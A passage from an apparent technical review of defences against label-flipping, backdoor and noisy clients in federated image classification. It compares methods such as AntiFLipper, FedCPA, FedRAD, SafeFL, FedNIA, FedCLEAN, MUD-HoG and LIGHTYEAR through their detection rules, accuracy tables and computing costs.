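Yaldiz and colleagues built a defence, CosDefense, on their finding. The server computes the cosine similarity between the last layer of each client's update and the last layer of the global model, ignores the sign, and rejects every client whose score is above the average. They tested it against *inner product manipulation*, in which attackers craft updates that make the combined update point away from the honest one. They used 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and the server selected ten per round. They gave half of each class's images to one of ten client groups and divided the rest among the other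 groups. CosDefense reached 83.4% accuracy on MNIST and 52.0% on CIFAR-10, while the better of the two defences they compared it with, a median with limits on update length, reached 19.3% and 20.9%.

Those attackers sent crafted updates instead of training on wrong labels, so we can learn little from the test about the malicious clients in *FedRAD*. The rule also rejects at least one client whenever the scores differ, because at least one score is then above the average.

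### Checking the last layer against reported accuracy

*AntiFLipper* combines a last-layer check with a signal that does not come from the parameters. For the check, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the clients' last-layer updates and computes each client's cosine similarity $s_j$ to it. It treats client $j$ as inconsistent if

$$\frac{s_j - \mathrm{med}(s)}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(s)} < -3.$$

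MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the similarities from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the similarities follow a normal distribution.

This cutoff adapts to the spread among clients, so a wide spread can push it too low to flag anyone. If the median similarity is 0.8 and the MAD is 0.05, the server flags clients below 0.58. If uneven data lower the median to 0.3 and raise the MAD to 0.3, the cutoff is −1.03. Cosine similarity cannot go below −1, so the server flags no one.

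The other signal is the global model's accuracy on each client's data. Before training, each client tests the model and reports, for every class, how many examples it has and how many the model got right. A client with flipped labels will report low accuracy, but so will an honest client whose images are mostly hard to classify, so the server works out what accuracy to expect from each client's mix of classes. If the model recognises 50% of cats and 90% of trucks, a client with 80% cats and 20% trucks should report 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, and only a lower figure is suspicious.

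In CIFAR-10 runs at α = 0.1 with no attackers, a server using the uncorrected accuracy excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients. With this correction and the last-layer check, it excluded none. The server lowers the weight of suspicious clients over many rounds and permanently excludes those that collect six flags, up to 40% of all clients.

The next table comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments in which 8 of 20 clients swapped all their labels in pairs. It gives the share of attackers caught and, after the slash, the share of healthy clients wrongly rejected, averaged over three runs. In the last row, the attackers trained on wrong labels but reported their accuracy on the correct ones.

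| Method | IID | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | 100% / 0% | 46% / 8% | 21% / 28% |
| Last-layer check alone | not tested | 100% / 0% | 4% / 3% |
| Both signals, honest reports | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 96% / 0% |
| Both signals, faked reports | not tested | 100% / 0% | 4% / 6% |

At α = 1, the last-layer check alone caught every attacker, and the final accuracy was as high as with both signals. The check also caught the attackers that faked their reports, whereas the accuracy signal alone found only 62% of those.

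At α = 0.1, the check missed 23 of the 24 attackers over the three runs because the healthy clients' updates already differed so widely that the attackers were not outliers. Reported accuracy helped detect the attackers the check missed, as long as they reported it honestly, but all the attackers were excluded in only two runs, after an average of 70 rounds.

When attackers faked their reports at α = 0.1, both signals failed, and the final accuracy was 43.1%, about the same as the 43.8% from plain averaging. With such uneven data, a few clients hold most of each class. If the main holders of a class are malicious, the server's estimate of how well the model recognises that class comes mostly from their own reports. Their low figures then lower the expected accuracy too, so the correction that protects honest clients with unusual data also makes the attackers look normal. *AntiFLipper* leaves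 this case as an open problem.

### Why LFighter did worse in the later test

At α = 1 on CIFAR-10, LFighter withstood the attack in its own paper but detected only 46% of attackers in the *AntiFLipper* experiments. Its final accuracy in those experiments was 59.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points across runs.

Much of the difference probably comes from the type of attack. Relabelling dogs as cats concentrates the damage in two rows, the pattern LFighter is designed to detect. Swapping all ten classes in pairs spreads the damage over all ten rows, but LFighter examines only two. With IID data, those two rows were still enough to identify every attacker. At α = 1, differences in the healthy clients' class mixes could hide the evidence.

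The attack in *FedRAD*, which sets every label to 0, falls between these cases. When the model gives every digit the same probability, a malicious client's gradient is nine times as long in the row for 0 as in any other row. LFighter would therefore probably select the row for 0, and the other row it selected would matter less. None of these studies tested LFighter against this attack.

LFighter also caught fewer attackers when they flipped fewer labels. At α = 1, it caught 46% of the attackers that flipped half their labels and 17% of those that flipped a quarter. In the same tests, combining the last-layer check with reported accuracy caught all of them. But these weaker attacks did so little damage that plain averaging, which kept the attackers' correctly labelled data, was slightly more accurate.

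Both methods take little computing time. When the server processed 20 ResNet-18 updates on an ordinary processor, LFighter took 0.21 seconds and the combined method 0.17, compared with 4.1 seconds for Multi-Krum on the full updates.

### Choosing parameters by importance

Some defences also select parameters outside the last layer. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) applies a rule such as Krum to each layer separately, replaces Euclidean with cosine distance, and limits the length of the gradients. Layers with millions of parameters can then no longer dominate small ones, and the paper proves that the original rule's guarantee still holds. (The α in the title is an angle in the definition of robustness, not the Dirichlet α.)

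In *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, Han, Park and colleagues (2023) rank parameters by importance, defined as the size of a parameter multiplied by the size of its change during local training. They found that healthy clients mostly agree on which parameters matter most and which matter least, even with uneven data, while malicious clients' rankings differ at both ends. Their defence, FedCPA, lists each client's top 1% and bottom 1% of parameters, then measures how much two clients' lists overlap and how similarly they rank the parameters they share. In ResNet-18, each list contains about 110,000 parameters, compared with 5,130 in the whole last layer.

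The test used α = 0.5 and 20 clients, 4 of which were malicious and gave all their training images random labels. The table shows the global model's final accuracy on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.8% | 86.1% | 24.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.0% | 92.6% | 35.9% |
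| FedCPA | 74.4% | 93.2% | 34.9% |

FedCPA's final accuracy was never more than 1.4 points above that of Multi-Krum, which uses all the parameters, so selecting parameters made little difference to accuracy under this attack. Selection mattered more for backdoors. When 80% of the attackers' data carried a backdoor, the backdoor worked 12.5% of the time with FedCPA on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.4% with Multi-Krum.

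The number of parameters also mattered most for backdoors. With 0.5% of the parameters at each end of the ranking, the backdoor worked 63.4% of the time, and with 5% it worked 51.6% of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that too few parameters give too little evidence and that too many include differences caused by uneven data. Against label flipping, accuracy stayed between 71.4% and 74.9% for every number of parameters they tried.

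Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, choose parameters by how unusual they are. For parameter $j$ of a client's update $u$, their indicator is

$$|u_j| + \frac{\big|\,|u_j| - m_j\,\big|}{m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the median size of that parameter's change across clients. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Most changes are far smaller than 1, so the second term dominates. If a parameter changes by 0.01 and the median is 0.001, the terms are 0.01 and 9. The server's partner, an outside organisation with a trusted dataset, keeps the 30% of each update with the highest values and compares them with an update it trains itself. FL-OA also changes how clients train, to make healthy updates more alike.

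In one comparison of seven healthy and three malicious clients on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, cosine similarity separated the two groups when computed on the selected parameters but not when computed on all parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not state α for that comparison, but they report accuracy at α = 0.1 with half of 100 clients malicious. The table shows the effect of auditing different shares of the parameters. Some attackers sent Gaussian noise in place of an update, and others used Neurotoxin, which restricts the malicious changes to chosen parameters.

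| Network and attack | All parameters | Top 70% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Gaussian noise | 35.6% | 37.5% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-18, Neurotoxin | 38.3% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-50, Neurotoxin | 43.9% | 44.6% | 43.0% |

Using fewer parameters helped in three of the four cases, by at most 3.8 points. In the fourth, using the top 30% worked worse than using all the parameters. These attackers did not flip labels, so the gain may not carry over to *FedRAD*'s malicious clients. The method also worked poorly when each client held only two classes. In that setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 60% even without attackers, compared with 79% at α = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to their change to local training.

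One reason given for comparing only some parameters is the *curse of dimensionality*, the tendency of distances between random vectors to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows, but this alone would not hide an attacker. Suppose two healthy models are about 2 apart and differ independently in each of 535,818 parameters. Their squared distance averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. A label flip that shifts two rows by a combined distance of 0.5 adds 0.25, more than 30 times that standard deviation, and would stand out even more in a larger network. Distances between real healthy clients vary much more, which can hide an attacker, because differences in class mix and dataset size change many parameters together. Leaving out parameters helps only if it removes more of this shared variation than of the attack.

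### Attacks outside the chosen parameters

A server that compares only the last layer can miss some faulty clients, even though faulty clients are the easiest to catch when it compares all the parameters. A faulty client that adds noise to every parameter still stands out. In the MNIST network from earlier sections, the last layer has 2,570 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 4.47 has a length of about 227 there. But if a fault corrupts only the first two layers, the last layer is exactly what a healthy client would send, so the server can't detect the fault. To catch it, the server would need a second check on the whole update, such as a limit on its length.

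An attacker that knows about the check can also adapt. *AntiFLipper* notes that a malicious client could evade its check by steering the client's last-layer update towards the median. Comparing only the most important parameters can also miss attacks. When Han and colleagues removed the least important parameters from their comparison, accuracy under label flipping fell from 74.9% to 67.6%. Removing the most important ones lowered it only to 74.0%. They suggest that attacks use parameters that normal training barely changes.

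For label flipping on uneven data, the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) recommends filtering more cautiously and, when the skew is strong, using a trusted signal such as a validation set. Shrestha and Joshi had a validation set and compared whole updates of a small network with 105,866 parameters. At α = 0.1, with 20% of 50 clients flipping labels on MNIST, their server rejected 88.6% of the malicious updates and 23.1% of the healthy ones, and final accuracy was 95.3%. Accuracy was 96.4% when they instead kept every update and gave less trusted clients less weight.

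## What evidence other than parameters can reveal malicious clients?

A server that has a client's parameters can also run the client's model and examine its predictions. Sturluson and colleagues designed FedRAD to do this because they expected parameters to expose faulty clients more readily than malicious ones. Later defences use a model's loss on artificial examples, the activity inside its layers, a client's record over many rounds, or other clients' judgements.

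### Counting who gives the median answer

FedRAD's server holds a set of unlabelled images, 10,000 in the MNIST experiments. It needs no labels because it only compares the models' answers with one another. For each image, a model computes ten *logits*, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. In every round the server takes these steps:

1. For each image and each digit, find the median of the clients' logits and give one point to the client that supplied it.
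2. Average the clients' models, weighting each client by its points multiplied by its number of training examples.
3. Train the averaged model on the same images to reproduce the median logits.

If client $k$ has $c_k$ points and $n_k$ training examples, step 2 gives

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k c_k}{\sum_l n_l c_l}\, w^k.$$

Step 3 is a form of *knowledge distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate the predictions of others.

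In a small example, five clients classify two images as 0, 1 or 7. Clients A, B and C are healthy. D is malicious and has learned to classify every image as 0. E is faulty, and its noisy parameters produce very large logits.

| Client | Logits for 0, 1 and 7 on an image of a 7 | Logits for 0, 1 and 7 on an image of a 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, 2, 5 | 6, −1, −2 | 2 |
| B | −1, 1, 8 | 4, −2, −3 | 2 |
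| C | −3, 0, 6 | 9, 0, −1 | 1 |
| D (malicious) | 9, −4, −3 | 7, −4, −4 | 1 |
| E (faulty) | −310, 480, 250 | 520, 90, −770 | 0 |
| Median | −2 (A), 1 (B), 6 (C) | 7 (D), −1 (A), −3 (B) | |

If the clients have equal amounts of data, A and B each get a third of the weight, C and D a sixth each, and E nothing. D earns its only point by correctly classifying the image of a 0. On the first image, the median logit is highest for 7, which is correct. Averaging the logits instead would give −61.4, 95.8 and 53.2, so E alone would make the server classify the 7 as a 1.

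In the MNIST experiments, 10,000 images and ten digits gave 100,000 points per round, or 3,333 for each of the 30 clients if shared equally. Sturluson and colleagues found that noisy clients got almost none. Malicious clients got some, but fewer on average than healthy ones, even on uneven data.

A rough calculation shows why noisy clients score so low. Noise with a standard deviation of 4.47 grows as it passes through the layers. In the network with 535,818 parameters, it produces logits of about 150,000, assuming ReLU units and pixel values between 0 and 1. Healthy logits rarely exceed a few tens, so a noisy logit almost never falls within their range.

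A malicious model's logits have ordinary sizes. On an image of a 7, its logits for 0 and 7 are clearly wrong, but its logits for the other eight digits are low, like a healthy model's. On an image of a 0, all ten may look normal. Suppose malicious clients are as likely as healthy ones to supply the median wherever their logits look normal, and never do elsewhere. On images of a 7, ten malicious clients among 30 would then get about 27% of the points for supplying the median, when an equal share would be 33%. They would therefore be much harder to identify than faulty clients from their predictions, as they are from their parameters.

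### Why FedRAD still withstands the attack

FedRAD nevertheless had almost the same error with either kind of bad client. The table compares it with simpler versions that Sturluson and colleagues also tested. FedDF, an earlier method, averages the models without scoring the clients, then trains the averaged model to match the average logits. FedDFmed uses the median logits instead. FedRADnoise is FedRAD with random noise in place of the server's images. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified, averaged over five runs.

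| Method | 10 faulty, IID | 10 malicious, IID | 10 faulty, α = 0.1 | 10 malicious, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.03 | 17.33 | 90.10 | 38.09 |
| FedDF | 90.06 | 65.20 | 89.71 | 61.49 |
| FedDFmed | 81.02 | 8.34 | 90.11 | 16.74 |
| FedRAD | 5.44 | 5.89 | 12.63 | 13.09 |
| FedRADnoise | 5.29 | 90.20 | 13.07 | 59.49 |

FedRAD handles malicious clients mainly by training on the median logits, and faulty clients by scoring them. With malicious clients, FedDFmed achieves most of the gain by training on the median logits without any scores, cutting the error from 17% to 8%. With faulty clients, FedDFmed fails because it starts from a noisy average, so the scores are needed to keep the noise out. FedRAD can therefore tolerate inaccurate detection of malicious clients, since it gives them slightly less weight and then corrects much of the damage they do.

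This correction does not always work. When Sturluson and colleagues added the same distillation step to AFA, the error with ten malicious clients was 13.11% on IID data, but 90.20% in every run at α = 0.5. AFA had probably rejected so many healthy clients that the attackers dominated both the average and the medians. FedRAD also broke down with ten faulty, ten malicious and ten healthy clients, although its error of about 60% on IID data was lower than any other method's.

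The results for FedRADnoise show how much FedRAD depends on suitable images. Random noise is enough to expose faulty clients, whose logits are enormous on any input. With malicious clients on IID data, however, the global model learned to classify every image as a 0. This probably happened because healthy models disagree about noise while malicious models all predict 0, which shifts the medians towards 0, and distillation then trains the global model to predict 0 as well.

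The FedRAD experiments used MNIST images for both the server and the clients, which is a favourable case. They do not show how well FedRAD works when the server's images differ from the clients' or when the task is harder than recognising digits.

### Examples that the server makes itself

Many servers have no suitable images. Sturluson and colleagues suggested generating some artificially, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* proposes a defence, SafeFL, that does this. For the first 25 rounds, or 30 for two of the paper's five datasets, the server groups the clients' models with k-means, averages only the largest group and stores the resulting global model. It then searches for 100 artificial examples that would have changed the global model as the clients' real data did.

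To do this, the server picks a stored model $w^a$ at random, trains it for 15 steps on the artificial examples, and compares the result with the global model from 15 rounds later. It adjusts the inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{X,Y}\ \lVert \mathrm{Train}_{15}(w^a; X, Y) - w^{a+15} \rVert^2.$$

For CIFAR-10 it repeats this 5,000 times. The examples don't have to resemble the clients' data, as long as malicious models have a higher loss on them than healthy ones.

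In each later round, the server measures every client's loss on the 100 examples. One version of SafeFL rejects the clients whose loss is above the median and, among the rest, gives more weight to those with lower losses. The other version groups clients by loss and keeps only the largest group, so it need not reject anyone when all the losses are similar.

In a label-flipping test on CIFAR-10, with 30 of 100 clients malicious and moderately uneven data, the median version classified 96% of clients correctly and the grouping version 100%. Six of the seven rival detectors scored between 76% and 91%. The seventh, DeepSight, which analyses the clients' updates, also scored 100%. The test shows that the loss on artificial examples can expose wrong labels, but not that a server needs this loss to detect them.

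The median version's score is also hard to reconcile with its rule. If the server rejects half of 100 clients and 30 are malicious, at least 20 of the rejected clients are healthy, so it can classify at most 80% of clients correctly. With no attackers, the limit is 50%, yet the reported figure is 94%. The experiments must have used a different rule or way of counting. The grouping version does not have this problem.

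SafeFL still depends on comparing parameters during its first 25 or 30 rounds. If malicious clients belong to the largest group in those rounds, the stored models will contain some of their errors, and so will the artificial examples. When the server grouped clients with mean-shift instead of k-means in the early rounds, the share of clients classified correctly on CIFAR-10 fell from between 95% and 100% to between 72% and 83%, depending on the attack.

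The method also worked when each client had only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In that setting, the grouping version classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly under six attacks, though none of the attacks was plain label flipping.

### Activity inside the network

Two defences from 2025 examine a model's *activations*, the numbers that its hidden layers produce for a given input. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, explain why these can be more informative than parameters. Let $\phi(W)$ be the average activations of a model with parameters $W$. If a client changes the global parameters $W_G$ by a small amount $\Delta$, then

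$$\lVert \phi(W_G+\Delta) - \phi(W_G)\rVert^2 \approx \Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. Ordinary Euclidean distance counts every parameter equally. This distance gives more weight to changes that affect what the network does and ignores changes that have no effect.

FedNIA's server feeds 100 random-noise inputs to every client's model and averages the activations in each layer. It also trains an *autoencoder* on the current global model's activations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error on a client's activations suggests the client's model behaves differently from the global one. The server rejects every client whose error is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

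This threshold limits how many attackers the server can catch. Hallaji and colleagues justify it with *Cantelli's inequality*, which implies that at most $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of any set of values can be $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above their mean. With $\lambda = 2$, that is one fifth, or six of 30 clients. If ten of the 30 were malicious, as in the *FedRAD* experiments, at least four would get through in every round.

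Hallaji and colleagues ran tests with up to ten malicious clients out of 50, on three image datasets split with α = 0.5. FedNIA had the best average rank against every type of attack, but under label flipping its lead over FLAME, a defence that clusters the clients' updates, was not statistically significant.

Three differences may explain why FedNIA succeeded with random noise and FedRADnoise failed. FedNIA doesn't train the global model on the noise, so the noise cannot teach that model wrong answers. It also uses activations from all layers, and it faced a smaller share of attackers. These experiments do not establish which difference mattered most.

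*FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) uses real images instead. The server trains its own copy of the model on 250 labelled images and collects activations during training. It subtracts the activations' geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and trains an autoencoder on the result. In each round, it does the same subtraction for the clients' activations and measures the autoencoder's reconstruction error for each client.

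The server then sorts the clients by reconstruction error and accepts them from the lowest up until it reaches a gap wider than 0.3 times the full range of errors. It rejects every client beyond that gap.

Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FedCLEAN, an activation-based defence, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 30% of them attackers, and 50 clients chosen per round. Some tests divided the data among clients using a Dirichlet split with α = 1, and others gave each client only two classes. FedCLEAN caught every attacker in every test and blocked fewer than 1% of honest clients, even when there was no attack. FedCAM, an earlier defence of the same type that rejects clients with above-average errors, blocked about 48% of honest clients when there was no attack.

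The gap rule may work less well with fewer clients. If honest errors were spread at random over their range, a gap that wide would occur in about half the rounds with ten clients, but almost never with 50. Each time it occurred, the server would reject at least one honest hospital.

FedCLEAN's results also don't cover wrong labels. The attackers added noise, reversed their updates, enlarged them tenfold or sent the same value for every parameter. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which would stand out even in a simple comparison of parameters.

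### A client's record over many rounds

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, still compare updates, but over many rounds. They also separate malicious clients from *unreliable* ones, which train honestly on poor data such as blurred images. An unreliable client may be the only one with examples of a rare class, so excluding it can do harm.

Their defence, MUD-HoG, keeps two records for each client. The short history is the average of its last three updates, and the long history is the sum of all its updates. The server sorts the clients in this order:

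1. Reject clients whose short history points away from the median short history, because they have probably reversed their updates.
2. Group the remaining short histories. Within the smaller group, find the widest gap in distance from the typical client and reject those beyond it as clients that add noise.
3. Split the long histories into two groups with k-means and reject the smaller group as label flippers.
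4. Among the rest, look for the widest gap in direction and treat the clients beyond it as unreliable.

Unreliable clients stay in the average at half weight.

Over a long history, chance differences between rounds partly cancel out, as they do in FoolsGold's running totals. If a flip pushes a client's update by $s$ in the same direction every round, and random variation adds about $r$ per round, their totals after $T$ rounds are about $sT$ and $r\sqrt T$. The flip's effect relative to the random variation is then $\sqrt T$ times as large as in one round, or six times as large after 36 rounds.

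The effect of uneven data does not cancel out in this way, because a client that holds mostly 7s pushes the model in its own direction every round, just as a malicious client does. Adding up the rounds makes both clients easier to see but no easier to tell apart.

Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG with 40 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, split with α = 0.9. In one setting, three clients added noise, three reversed their updates, five flipped labels and three were unreliable. The unreliable clients blurred half their images and trained on only 30% of their data. The table shows the round, out of 40, in which the server first identified each type of client.

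| Type of client | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the update | 4 | 4 |
| Reversed update | 4 | 4 |
| One class relabelled | 5 | 6 |
| Three classes relabelled | 4 | 6 |
| Unreliable | 5 | 6 |

The server could not detect any client before round 4, because it spends the first three rounds building up a history. Label flippers therefore took at most two rounds longer to find than clients that added noise. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes this a fairer comparison than the *FedRAD* experiments, where the noise was very large. The result weakly supports the claim that malicious clients are harder to detect.

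As the share of malicious clients rose from 12.5% to as much as 47.5%, MUD-HoG's accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points. Its accuracy was never more than about 1.5 points above that of the best competing method.

The paper's detection ratio counts only the bad clients found, not the healthy clients that the server rejected by mistake. Such mistakes seem likely when there are few attackers, because MUD-HoG, like LFighter, rejects one of its two k-means groups in every round. MUD-HoG also assumes that attackers attack in every round and make up less than half the clients.

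### Letting clients judge one another

In each of these methods, one server decides which models are good for everyone. LIGHTYEAR, which Konstantin and colleagues propose in *Beyond Parameter Space*, has no central server. Every client sends its model to all the others, and each client uses private validation data to decide which models to combine with its own.

They argue that models with similar parameters can make very different predictions, so distance between parameters is a poor guide to how useful a model is. LIGHTYEAR instead uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). For a network with one output $f$ and parameters $\theta$, it is

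$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on the example $x'$ would change the prediction for $x$. Each client uses the NTK to compute an agreement score, which measures how similarly another model and its own behave on its validation data, and combines only the models whose scores are high enough. The client also adds a regularization term, which changes from round to round, to limit how far the chosen models can shift its own.

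This avoids some of the difficulty with honest disagreement between hospitals. Two hospitals that use different diagnostic thresholds can each leave out the other's model without anyone labelling either malicious. But a client's judgement depends on the quality of its data and model. A hospital whose export script writes 0 in every diagnosis column would probably prefer models that had learned the same mistake.

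Konstantin and colleagues report that LIGHTYEAR consistently beat nine other methods across five datasets. The malfunctioning clients in their experiments added noise, reversed their parameters or sent random weights. The experiments did not include wrong labels, so the case for using the NTK against malicious clients, as *FedRAD* defines them, rests on the general argument.

### Uneven data remains a problem

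Predictions, losses and activations all come from running a client's model. If a malicious client and an honest client with unusual data send identical parameters, their models behave identically on every input, so this evidence cannot distinguish the clients any better than the parameters can. Behaviour can still be easier to use than parameters, because a server with suitable examples can check whether a model makes good predictions instead of whether it is typical.

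Without attackers, FedRAD had an error of 9.38% at α = 0.1, close to the 9.13% of plain averaging, while the coordinate-wise median of the parameters had an error of 81%. A client that holds few 7s hardly trains on them, but it starts each round from a global model that may already recognise them. It can therefore still classify an image of a 7 sensibly, even though its update contains little information about 7s. This would be less true if clients trained for longer in each round and forgot more of what the global model had learned.

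Testing a model's predictions can also penalise honest clients heavily. In FedGuard, each client trains a small generator of artificial examples, and the server uses the examples to check every model's accuracy. When Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FedGuard with no attackers present, it blocked between 56% and 96% of the honest clients. A client with data from only two classes can look inaccurate on a test that covers all ten.

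Attackers can adapt to tests of behaviour as well. A server that tests a backdoored model on ordinary images may find nothing wrong. In some federated systems, clients exchange predictions on shared images instead of models. Because these predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, they can do less damage than unbounded parameters, but a group of malicious clients can still agree on the same wrong answer, and the server needs some reason to trust the other clients.

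### What the extra evidence costs

All these methods need more data, computing or storage than a plain average.

| Method | Data needed | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAD | 10,000 unlabelled images like the clients' | Run every model on every image, then train the average |
| SafeFL | None, apart from stored global models | Create 100 examples once, then run every model on them each round |
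| FedNIA | None | Run every model on 100 noise inputs and train an autoencoder for 50 epochs each round |
| FedCLEAN | 250 labelled images | Train an autoencoder once, then run every model on the images each round |
| MUD-HoG | None | Store four update-sized vectors per client |
| LIGHTYEAR | Private validation data at every client | Every client evaluates every other client's model |

FedRAD's server runs 30 models on 10,000 images, making 300,000 predictions per round. The clients' training also totals 300,000 predictions per round, although training takes more computation per image. SafeFL needed up to 22.4 gigabytes of extra storage. For ResNet-18, MUD-HoG's four vectors take about 180 megabytes per client if each number takes four bytes, or about 180 gigabytes for 1,000 clients.

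All six methods also need access to individual models, so none of them works with ordinary secure aggregation. Hallaji and colleagues argue that FedNIA reveals nothing beyond what a trusted server already sees, since the inputs are random noise. The paper on SafeFL acknowledges that storing many global models could expose information about clients' data, and suggests that clients add privacy noise. The highest noise level mentioned lowered the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 70%.

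In LIGHTYEAR, every client sends its model to all the others, so communication grows quickly with the number of clients. Ten hospitals would need 90 model transfers per round, compared with 20 through a central server. A thousand phones would need 999,000, compared with 2,000. Konstantin and colleagues therefore recommend it for fields such as medical imaging, where there are few clients and reliability is critical.
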